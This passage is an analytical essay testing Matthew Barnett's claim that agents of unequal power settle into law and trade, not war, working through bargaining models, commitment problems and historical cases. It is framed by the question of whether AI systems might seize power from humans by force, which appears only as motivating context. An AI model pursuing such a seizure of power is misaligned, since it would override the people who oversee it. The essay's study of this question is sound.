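# Law, Trade and War among Agents of Unequal Power

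## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

Agents of unequal power can fight, trade, or live under common rules that courts or custom uphold, or the strong can live off regular payments from the weak. An agent is anything that has aims and chooses how to pursue them, such as a person, a clan, a company, a state, or perhaps a computer program. Power is the ability to win a fight or impose losses on others. Theorists often write it as p, the agent's probability of winning a fight. Philosophers have asked since antiquity why the strong should accept any rules. In the twentieth century, economists and political scientists began to build mathematical models of the problem, in which fighting uses up resources that could go to production. Historians and anthropologists supply cases for testing these models.

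### Barnett's claim

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a writer on artificial intelligence and later a member of the start-up Mechanize, defended an optimistic answer in comments on an internet forum. The dispute was about whether AI systems would seize power by force (Barnett predicts that they will coexist peacefully with people), but the claim he rested his case on concerns agents in general. It has three parts:

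- Systems of law, compromise and trade emerge "relatively robustly" among agents who differ in power and in values and who need some way of getting what each of them wants.
- Working within such a system is "routinely more efficient" than going to war, even for an agent that is very powerful.
- A subset of agents who coordinate better among themselves than with everyone else need not bring the legal system down, at least not in a coup or a revolution.

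He gave two reasons for the comparison with war. War consumes resources that the fighters could have used elsewhere, and whoever starts a war may lose it, which is especially bad for anyone averse to risk. He still expected wars where some party is irrational, refuses to compromise or misjudges its chances of winning.

When another commenter raised the European conquest of Africa and the Americas, Barnett replied that those wars were between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the claim considerably. If peace among unequals depends on a legal order they already share, the claim is mostly about how law persists and much less about how it emerges among strangers.

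His wording about coups also leaves open the possibility of capture. He thought a well-coordinated group need not overthrow a legal order, meaning destroy it by force. In a captured legal system, the courts and statutes remain, but one group rewrites or applies the statutes to exclude or exploit the others. A country could have such a system for a century without a coup.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the claim is a forecast or a recommendation. When asked which he meant about giving AIs legal rights, Barnett said both. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, makes only the recommendation. In episode 44 of the interview podcast AXRP (2025), he argues that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk that they attack humanity. But if somebody has to grant these rights first, law does not emerge by itself in his account. Evidence that law would keep the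 peace once established does not show that anyone will establish it.

### Four questions in one

Barnett's claim runs together four questions:

1. Is there a bargain that both sides would prefer to war?
2. Does the bargain hold once they have struck it?
3. Does it grow into general law, or does it stay a private arrangement between two parties?
4. What does the weaker side get?

Suppose a farmer's field yields 100 sacks of grain a year, and a stronger neighbour comes every autumn to collect 80 of them as tribute. Both men prefer this bargain to a fight, which would trample part of the crop and might kill either of them. The bargain may hold for generations. But no rule binds the neighbour, who will demand 90 sacks as soon as he is strong enough to get them, and the deal does not protect the farmer in the next valley. The first farmer also gets little from it, since he keeps only 20 sacks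 of a crop that was all his before the neighbour arrived.

Whether such an arrangement could ever become law depends partly on how law is defined. *Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy* offers international law as a counterexample to the common view among economists that law is whatever a state enforces and so cannot exist without one. States have built up legal rules by treaty with no world government above them, and a group without a common ruler can also have courts, assemblies and rules for changing its rules. A definition that works with or without a state is that law consists of general rules that bind the strong as well as the weak and that somebody enforces, whether a government or the parties themselves. The international example is weak where power is unequal, because the system rests on consent and a powerful state can often decline to sign a treaty.

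### Two neighbours and a field

The basic vocabulary of game theory fits the farmer and his neighbour well enough. A game is a description of who chooses, what each can choose, and what everyone receives for every combination of choices. Say that each man can keep the peace or attack. If both keep the peace, the tribute goes through and the neighbour has 80 sacks, the farmer 20. If both attack, they fight over the harvest. The neighbour wins with probability p = 0.8 and the fighting costs each of them the equivalent of 10 sacks, so the neighbour can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 sacks and the farmer 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Catching the other man off guard pays better than an open fight. With some invented figures for surprise, the game looks like this (the neighbour's sacks come first in each cell):

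| | Farmer keeps the peace | Farmer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour keeps the peace** | 80, 20 | 60, 25 |
| **Neighbour attacks** | 90, 5 | 70, 10 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player would gain by changing only his own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both to attack, because attacking gets the neighbour 10 more sacks and the farmer 5 more, whatever the other does. So they end up with 70 and 10, when they would have had 80 and 20 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies when one player is much stronger, though textbooks usually give the two players equal payoffs.

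Going from 70 and 10 to 80 and 20 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Any such judgement needs a starting point, and two are easy to confuse. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. Here the two men would fight, leaving them with 70 and 10. The no-interaction baseline is what each would have if they had never met. The farmer would have the whole crop of 100 sacks, and the neighbour would have nothing from this field.

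The tribute leaves the farmer 10 sacks better off than the disagreement point but 80 sacks worse off than the no-interaction baseline. Barnett's argument about efficiency compares compromise with war, so it uses the disagreement point. A compromise can pass that test even if the weaker party would have done far better never to have met the stronger one. The no-interaction baseline is not always the higher of the two. If the neighbour owned the only mill within a day's ride, the farmer might gain from knowing him even after paying him.

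Bargains can also create value beyond the cost of the war they avoid. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the economic idea of gains from trade to power struggles between agents with different values. One of its examples is a conflict between deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who care about the suffering of individual animals. In the case of the field, suppose the neighbour wants grain and the farmer mainly wants grazing for his sheep after the harvest. They can then divide the uses of the land rather than the sacks, and each gets most of what he wants. So separate values, which Barnett's claim takes as given, sometimes make a bargain easier. They make it harder when both men need the same grain, because one can then gain only at the other's expense.

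The table covers a single autumn, but tribute comes round every year, and that gives each man something to lose. A discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's payoff is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a sack next year is worth nine tenths of a sack now. Suppose that one attack ends the arrangement for good and the two fight every year afterwards. By attacking, the neighbour gains 10 sacks this year (90 instead of 80) and loses 10 in every later year (70 instead of 80). Those later losses are worth

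10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ / (1 − δ)

today, which exceeds the gain of 10 once δ is above one half. The farmer would gain only 5 and lose 10 a year, so for him a δ above one third is enough. If both are that patient the tribute is self-enforcing: each keeps to it because he does better that way, with no judge or constable involved. With these figures the stronger man needs more patience than the weaker one to stay honest. Other figures could reverse that, but it is a reason not to assume that the strong will be the reliable party.

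Patience may not be enough when the bargain changes how strong each side is. Suppose a wall around the field stands on ground that could grow another ten sacks. Both men would like to pull it down and share the extra grain. Without the wall, though, the neighbour's chance of winning a fight rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the farmer would then lose more by fighting than he could hope to win. The neighbour could therefore demand the entire crop. He may sincerely promise not to, but he lacks commitment, a way of binding himself now to do something that he will later prefer not to do. So the farmer keeps his wall, and the ten sacks are never grown. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

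### Hobbes and natural equality

The best-known argument that everyone has reason to accept law begins with the premise that nobody is strong enough to be safe without it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes allowed that some men are stronger or quicker than others, but he thought the differences too small to justify anyone's claim to a privilege, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Because men have roughly equal abilities, they have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. Two men who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Without a common power over them, they live in a condition of war and have little reason to farm or build, because nobody can count on keeping the result.

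The way out is for each person to give up his claim to everything, provided the others do too. But promises give little security without force behind them, so Hobbes has people set up a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In game theory terms, the sovereign changes the payoffs. If the farmer and the neighbour would each be fined 20 sacks for attacking, keeping the peace becomes the better choice for both.

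Hobbes's argument depends on equality, which in turn depends on the weak being able to combine. One weak man seldom overpowers a strong one, but ten can. So people are equals in Hobbes's sense only while the weak can band together about as well as the strong. A group that coordinates much better than everyone else could escape the general vulnerability even if none of its members were stronger than the people outside it. Barnett's remark about better-coordinated subsets concerns this kind of group, so Hobbes's reasoning does not automatically apply to it.

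Hobbes also addressed unequal parties. He held that a sovereign can arise by conquest, when the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives, and that this promise binds them as firmly as one that equals make out of fear of each other. The result is order, which may last, but it is much harder to find anything in this arrangement that the conqueror owes the conquered.

Barnett's claim has to do its work where the rough equality is gone. Raise the neighbour's chance of winning to 0.99 and cut his cost of fighting to a single sack. He can now expect 98 sacks from a fight, so any bargain he prefers to war leaves the farmer with less than two. War is still wasteful, and there is still a compromise that would suit both men better, but the farmer will probably starve on it. (David Hume, a century after Hobbes, went on to the limiting case of creatures too weak to resist at all.)

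*The Emergence of Enforcement* presents a model in which power alone governs what agents do. A more powerful agent can seize what a weaker one has, at a cost, or the two can cooperate, for instance by trading, and produce more between them. As long as seizure is not too costly and cooperation is not overwhelmingly productive, the stronger agent in every unequal pair prefers to seize, and no trade takes place. This challenges the idea that trade emerges robustly, because the stronger agent's ability to seize prevents trade even though trade would produce more.

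The model also allows for weaker agents to be protected from robbery. If it costs less to seize from an agent who has taken more from others than it has lost, a third agent, more powerful than the would-be robber, may become an enforcer for those lower down, because anyone who robs them becomes easier to rob. If the farmer's neighbour had such a baron above him, he might find it wiser to buy the farmer's grain than to seize it. This protection depends on the assumption about costs and on there being a baron. *The Emergence of Enforcement* does not require power to follow a single ranking, so every agent may have some other agent to fear. But if one agent is more powerful than all the rest, no other agent can deter it in this way.

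## Why fighting wastes what could be divided

The tribute of 80 sacks was only one of the bargains open to the farmer and his neighbour. In a fight the neighbour could expect 70 sacks and the farmer 10, so any tribute between 70 and 90 would have left both men better off. The fight would have cost them the 20 sacks in between. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) showed that such a gap exists under very broad conditions whenever two parties find fighting costly.

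Fearon, a political scientist, argued that to explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides did not find a deal that both preferred to fighting. He imagined two players quarrelling over $100. They can split the money, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both expect to profit from it. But an even split gives them $50 each, and both do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30. So it explains little to say, as is common, that war breaks out when each side expects to gain more than it loses, or to say that no government was there to prevent it.

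### The bargaining range

Let the prize be worth 1. It might be all the territory between A and B, with x standing for the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything, and otherwise gets nothing. Either way A pays a cost a, and B pays a cost b. The value of war to A is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a,

and by the same reasoning its value to B is 1 − p − b. A prefers a peaceful division if x is greater than p − a. B keeps 1 − x, and prefers the division if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both prefer peace when

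p − a < x < p + b.

This is the bargaining range. Because both costs are positive, p − a always lies below p + b, so there is always some x that fits. (Where p + b comes to more than 1, the range simply stops at 1, since A cannot take more than everything.)

The width of the range is a + b, whatever the value of p. Making A stronger shifts the whole range in A's favour without narrowing it. This result is the best support for Barnett's claim about efficiency because it holds for any balance of power.

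Fearon measures the costs a and b relative to the value of the prize. Both are therefore large when two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if the war would do hardly any damage. A richer prize makes both numbers smaller, although the war kills just as many people.

### What the result assumes

Fearon assumes that the chance of winning is known, that neither side likes risk, and that the prize can be divided. He also treats each side as a single decision-maker who bears the losses from its own wars and does not enjoy fighting. A king who gains glory from a war while his subjects die in it may have a negative a, and if a + b is negative, the range is empty. Fearon thinks such cases are very important in practice but leaves them out.

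On the chance of winning, he asks only that the parties know there is one true p, even if their estimates of it differ. They then know that some bargain would beat war, but they may not be able to see which. If both players in the $100 quarrel feel certain of victory, each will want at least $80, and there is only $100 to share. More generally, suppose A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r. They can agree only if (p − a) + (r − b) is less than 1, or in other words if

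p + r < 1 + a + b.

Two well-informed parties have p + r = 1. The costs of war therefore measure how much combined overconfidence a peace can absorb.

Risk aversion makes a settlement more attractive, because the outcome of war is uncertain. Someone who is risk-averse prefers a sure half of the prize to a coin toss for all of it. Economists represent this with a utility function u, which gives the value of each share to its owner and flattens out as the share grows, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. A curve that flattens out between those two points lies above the straight line joining them, so u(p) is greater than p for any p strictly between 0 and 1. War is still worth only p − a to A, because A ends up with either the whole prize or nothing. A therefore prefers a sure share of p to war even if a is zero, and B likewise prefers a sure share of 1 − p.

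Suppose each side's utility u is the square root of its share and war costs nothing. With even odds, war gives each side an expected utility of 0.5, the same as a certain quarter of the prize, since √0.25 = 0.5. Both sides would therefore accept any share for A between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas two risk-neutral parties would both accept only an even split. Barnett was right to count risk aversion as a reason to compromise, but whether it benefits the weaker side depends on how the two bargain. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, a risk-neutral B would hold out for a tenth of the prize, while a B with the square-root function would settle for a hundredth. A would also accept less, 0.81 instead of 0.9.

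A party that is indifferent to risk may have the same reasons to settle if it uses the prize for production. Skaperdas (2006) works through several such cases in *Bargaining versus Fighting*. Suppose A and B have equal workforces and contest 100 hectares. Each side's harvest in tonnes is the square root of the hectares it holds, because extra land adds less and less when there is nobody free to work it. If A wins with probability 0.9, war gives A an expected 9 tonnes and B an expected 1. Dividing the land 90 to 10 gives them about 9.5 and 3.2. Even then, A has more land than its people can work well, and B has too little for its people. If B's labourers rented 40 of A's hectares, total output would rise from 12.6 tonnes to 14.1. A settlement can therefore make possible trade that increases the total to be shared, which is roughly the order of events Barnett has in mind.

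It may not be safe to assume that nobody loves risk. Fearon compares a leader who does to a compulsive gambler and can think of few possible examples besides Hitler, but the evidence on risk-taking is more mixed. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, found that democracies tend to be risk-averse, but that states moving from autocracy to democracy take more risks than states with settled governments. *Who takes risks?* (1997), a study of foreign policy making, found some people especially willing to gamble for gains. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, raises a conceptual objection, that talk of flattening utility curves is meaningful only if the goal can be measured on a scale with comparable intervals, such as hectares or dollars. Most international disputes are over things without such a scale.

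An agent's values might also make it prefer a gamble to an equal split. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on compromise describes an agent that wants to build a happy brain and values it in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all available matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half the maximum, so it would fight rather than accept an equal split. Such agents are probably rare, according to the essay.

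The remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided, but Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle. Even when a prize looks impossible to split, as the Spanish throne did when France and Prussia went to war over it in 1870, the parties can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Nobody seems to have proposed that two princes take turns as king of Spain, but the obstacle was convention rather than the nature of a throne.

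Drawing lots does restore the range in principle. A lottery that gives A the prize with probability p is worth as much as a war with the same odds and no costs. But the loser of the draw may not keep to the agreement, since in the $100 quarrel he would get nothing if he kept his word and could expect $30 if he fought. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore argues that the problem in these cases is commitment, and that indivisible prizes are not a separate explanation of war.

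### When one side is much stronger

Here are four disputes, from the even match over $100 to a very lopsided one:

| Chance that A wins (p) | A's cost (a) | B's cost (b) | Share for A that both prefer to war | What is left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989 to 1 | 0 to 0.011 |

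At p = 0.9, B can hope for at most 15 per cent of the prize and may well get less. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, it will ask for just under 0.95, leaving B barely better off than if it had fought. A standard alternative, John Nash's bargaining solution, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement point. Here it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Both outcomes are efficient, so B cannot predict from efficiency alone which one to expect.

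At p = 0.99, war would destroy only 1.1 per cent of the prize, and most of that loss would fall on B. A bargain would leave B with at most 1.1 per cent, and A could offer practically nothing because B's expected result from fighting is zero. War would still be wasteful, as it was for the farmer whose neighbour almost always won.

The range of acceptable divisions also depends on who bears the costs of war. In one version of Skaperdas's model, only the loser bears them, so the weaker side carries most of the expected cost because it loses more often. If the loser's cost is a tenth of the prize and p is 0.9, A will accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89, and B no less than 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01. The range is as wide as in the 0.9 row of the table, since war destroys a tenth of the prize in both cases, but it has shifted by 0.04 in A's favour. If defeat means death or enslavement, B may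 accept any terms.

A narrow range of acceptable settlements can easily disappear. Skaperdas suggests that the enormous losses expected from nuclear war have helped to prevent one, because they create a wide range of acceptable settlements, which leaves room for other things to go wrong. By the same reasoning, war is harder to prevent when a strong party expects to lose little by fighting a weak one. At p = 0.99, B need only believe that it has three chances in a hundred of winning, instead of one, for the range to disappear. Guarding a settlement can also use up the margin. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) shows that fighting becomes the better choice when it costs less than the arms needed to keep the peace. For a very strong party, then, settling may be more efficient than war by too small a margin to have much influence on what it does.

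### When the parties want different things

So far A and B have valued the same things, and peace has saved them only the costs of fighting and any losses from risk or badly distributed land. They can gain much more from peace when they value different things, as when the neighbour wanted grain and the farmer wanted grazing. Suppose the prize consists of land and sea. A gives the land a weight of 0.8 and the sea 0.2, while B does the reverse, so each would value having everything at 1. A would win a war with probability 0.9. Leaving aside its costs, war is worth 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. A settlement that gives A nine tenths of both the land and the sea, and B the rest, is worth the same to each of them as war.

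They can do better by letting A have all the land and half the sea:

- A gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.
- B gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

If A takes all the land and half the sea, B is four times as well off as in a war, and A loses nothing. If A still takes all the land, both sides prefer peace as long as A's share of the sea is between one half and seven eighths. Nash's solution would give A about 69 per cent of the sea, leaving A with 0.94 and B with 0.25. If A could dictate terms, it would take close to seven eighths, and B would be back near 0.1. Both sides can gain because they value land and sea differently, but the weaker side may receive almost none of the gain.

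B's gain is also limited. In this example, A loses 0.2 for each 0.8 that B gains when A gives up sea, so B can get at most four times what it would expect from war. That limit is 0.4 at p = 0.9 but only 0.04 at p = 0.99. Differences in what the two sides value can multiply what the weaker side gets, but if it would expect very little from war, it still gets little.

B does much better if A hardly cares about the sea. If A puts a weight of 0.999 on land and 0.001 on sea, B can have the whole sea even at p = 0.99, because the land alone is worth more to A than the war. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which most people would be content to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where. The utilitarians could have all the other galaxies, and both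 groups would get nearly everything they want, largely because the stronger group's wants are limited.

Trade of this kind can be based on moral convictions as well as appetites. *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Neither would do this otherwise, and each thinks the trade makes the world better. But if Victoria and Paul fail to agree, they can carry on as before, whereas the disagreement point between A and B is a war that B will probably lose.

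The gain vanishes if both sides want the same resource without limit. Suppose one agent values only paperclips and another only staples, each in direct proportion to their number, and both are made from the same metal. If the paperclip maker would win a fight with probability 2/3, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out, it is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the metal and a two-thirds chance of all of it. The staple maker is equally indifferent about its third. Every kilogram that one gains the other loses at the same rate, so a deal can help both only by sparing them the losses of a fight. The two agents have completely different values, but whether they can gain from trade depends on whether they want different resources. Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two believers who both prize worship but serve different gods each have more to trade with an environmentalist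 than with each other.

One exception is a good that everyone values at least a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who each value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good. If pooling their resources gets each of them a million times as much of the shared good, they are all a thousand times better off, even though none of them ever tires of either good. This works less well when resources are unequal. A party that already holds 99 per cent of the resources would get only about 1 per cent more of the shared good by bringing in everyone else. If it valued that good at a thousandth of its private one, it would rather spend its resources on the private one.

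Different values also create new ways to extort. Once A knows how much B loves the sea, A can threaten to poison it and lose little by doing so. The threat lowers B's disagreement point, and B may then make concessions just to be no worse off than before the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such threats could cancel the benefits of compromise, and they are not confident that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably ruled them out.

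### From a possible bargain to an actual one

Fearon proves that a better bargain than war exists, but not that the two sides will reach it. Skaperdas lists many reasons to settle, yet concedes that wars and lawsuits are routine, and that rich countries with strong reasons to avoid war fought devastating ones in the first half of the twentieth century. Fearon attributes failures to settle to private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and to promises that one side will later want to break.

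People miss efficient bargains even when nobody is armed and courts are available. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should agree to cut some of their opposing spending and give the money to a cause both approve of. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay repeats the idea, and its author had not heard of any organisation that does this. Perhaps each side overrates its own campaigns, or donors care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

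A bargain may not last, because p may change after the deal, as it would if the farmer pulled down his wall. A bargain can also satisfy the inequality without being lawful, as a protection racket does, because the two parties settle the share x between themselves.

On fairness, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay accepts that more powerful parties get more of what they want from a compromise, and sees no way to avoid this. The formula includes each side's chance of winning and the costs of fighting, but not who held the prize beforehand, so the no-interaction baseline does not affect the result.

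## Why agents fight even though it is wasteful

Fearon's two obstacles to a peaceful settlement are private information and promises that one side will later want to break. Other writers add that an armed peace can be so expensive that a war wastes less. None of these explanations requires anyone to be irrational.

### Hidden strength

Barnett expected wars where a party misjudges its chances of winning. Fearon agrees that such misjudgements happen, but asks why they persist. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of p. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other does not, and they could find the bargaining range by pooling what they know. So the cause of the war must be whatever stops them from sharing this private information about their own strength or determination.

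One obstacle to avoiding war is that an agent can claim to be willing to fight whether or not it is. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had meant to back down. In Fearon's model, if a state demanded less from opponents who claimed to be tough, every opponent would claim to be tough. The state therefore learns nothing from the claim, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

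A party may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Their estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5, so a settlement was possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting came to at least about half the value of the prize. Japan's estimate was more accurate, because it had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength in negotiations, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

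The uncertainty matters because A has to choose how much to demand. Suppose A and B quarrel over 100 sacks of grain, and each loses 10 sacks by fighting, whoever wins. A does not know whether B is weak or strong, but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is weak. Against a weak B, A wins with probability 0.8, so a weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10 sacks from a fight. Against a strong B, A wins with probability 0.5, so a strong B expects 50 − 10 = 40.

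| A demands | A weak B | A strong B | What A can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sacks | accepts | accepts | 60 |
| 90 sacks | accepts | fights | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 |

A does better by demanding 90 sacks, despite a 30 per cent chance of war. If B is strong, they fight, even though B would have settled for 40 sacks and A would have been better off giving them up. Powell calls this a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer is safer but leaves A with less when B accepts it. With these figures, the larger demand is better for A whenever A thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to be weak. If a fight cost A 50 sacks instead of 10, A would have to be more than two thirds sure that B is weak.

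Fearon's own version of the problem shows what happens when the parties agree on the odds and A is unsure only of B's cost of fighting. Let the prize be worth 1 again, and suppose A knows only that b lies somewhere between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. B will fight if A demands more than p + b. A demand of p + z therefore leads to war with probability z/m, and A can expect

(z/m)(p − a) + (1 − z/m)(p + z).

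This is largest when z = (m − a)/2, and the risk of war is then ½(1 − a/m). If a is 0.1 and m is 0.3, A accepts a one-in-three chance of war. As A's losses from fighting fall towards zero, the risk it accepts rises towards one half. A party that loses little by fighting is therefore more dangerous to bargain with, even if it would always rather have its demands met than fight.

The risk falls again when A is almost certain to win, because A cannot demand more than the whole prize. At p = 0.99, with the same a and m, A demands everything. B fights only if its cost is below 0.01, which happens one time in thirty, and otherwise gives up the whole prize peacefully.

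The obvious remedy is an inspector whom both sides trust, who could in principle report the odds without revealing anyone's war plans. Without one, a party can back its words by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing an alliance or stationing soldiers abroad, and a leader can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. But a signal is convincing only if a weaker or less determined party would hesitate to send it. Convincing signals therefore tend to be dangerous, such as a mobilisation that is hard to reverse, and Fearon notes that they can make war more likely. War itself can also be a signal. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens fought much larger opponents in wars they expected to lose because they wanted a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

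Hidden information may explain only some actual wars. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness during a crisis convinced leaders that they were less likely to win than they had thought. If secrets about military strength were often decisive, such cases should be common. He takes this as a sign that ordinary errors of reasoning may matter more. Powell points out that long civil wars are hard to explain by hidden information, because after years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength quite well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Hidden information also does not explain the outbreak of the Second World War very well. Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler during 1939 as it learned more about his aims.

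### Promises that a growing power cannot keep

Now suppose that neither side has any secrets. A prize yields 1 a year, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1, once, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on. B, the stronger side today, must decide whether to fight now or make peace.

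1. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
2. If B keeps the peace, the most that A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From next year, A can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from a war, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most 10 − 6 = 4 for B, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today.
4. The best peace that B can count on is therefore worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6.

B attacks because attacking is worth 6 to it and peace is worth at most 4.6. Peace is worth 4.6 only if A settles next year for what it could get by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes all the demands, so A leaves B only what B could expect from a later war, 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B.

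The war is wasteful because it leaves B with 6 and A with 2 when there were 10 to share. Both would prefer a treaty giving B 65 per cent of the prize every year, which is worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A. But next year A could expect 6 from a war and only 3.5 from the treaty, and no court could make A keep to the treaty. This is the commitment problem of the farmer's wall, except that A grows stronger without B conceding anything.

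Powell found that bargaining fails in this way whenever the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace. A's expected gain from a war next year is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 today, against 2 from a war this year, so the shift is 3.4. This is larger than the surplus, which is the 10 − (6 + 2) = 2 that a war would destroy. He argues that the same mechanism explains coups and long civil wars, in which a temporarily strong side uses force to secure its position before it weakens.

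This is a serious gap in Barnett's claim. He made exceptions for parties that are irrational, refuse to compromise or misjudge their chances, and none of these describes A or B. The attacker is also the more powerful of the two. War is inefficient for B, but this does not help A, because A will later want to break any efficient bargain.

Fearon stresses that a declining state like B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it fears a future attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even if Russia never attacked Austria or Germany, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which would have made the Austro-Hungarian Empire less stable. A Russian promise of restraint was not worth proposing because it obviously could not have been enforced. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that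 every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one that a state starts before the balance of power turns against it. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so its fear of decline probably made it more willing to risk war rather than determined to have one.

A slower shift in power makes peace easier. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year, so that it takes four years to go from 0.3 to 0.7. A can then let B have the entire prize for those four years and take its larger share afterwards. This gives B

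1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 × 4 = 6.06,

slightly more than the 6 it could get by attacking at once. B also has no reason to attack in any of the later years, because its prospects in a war fall faster than the value of what remains of the deal. A is willing to wait because 6 from the fifth year on is worth 3.9 today, and a war now is worth only 2. If the rise took three years, though, B would get only 5.6 from peace and would attack.

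A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. In European diplomacy before the twentieth century, a state that gained territory was often expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom as a way to remove their reason to attack. The custom works for territory, but a state can't easily hand over a growing population or a faster rate of invention.

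The thing in dispute is often itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid. Such a concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand, but it need not lead to war, according to a 1996 result of Fearon's that Powell describes. If small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side can demand a little more each time and leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting. The weaker side then keeps conceding, and the two never go to war.

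Bargaining over land can break down when a small piece of it, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes each side's chance of winning a war. How large the jump must be to cause war depends on who sets the terms. If the side demanding land sets them, any jump can lead to war between patient parties. If the side giving it up sets them, Powell calculates that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points. The side that sets the terms keeps most of what is saved by avoiding war, so it can lose more before war becomes the better choice.

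Shifts of power within one side can also start a war. Powell imagines a state whose rulers must give their domestic rivals a minimum share of whatever the state has. Say that this share is a tenth, that the state would win a war with probability 0.8, and that the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the state were a single agent, it would accept 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the prize instead of fighting. But suppose its rulers have only an even chance of staying in office if they make peace, and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. When peace brings the state a share x, the rulers can expect (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)x = 0.5x. War gives them

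0.8 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.59.

Some leaders would rather fight than accept the entire prize as a gift. Their rivals would gain by promising them a generous share after they leave office, but would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

### The advantage of striking first

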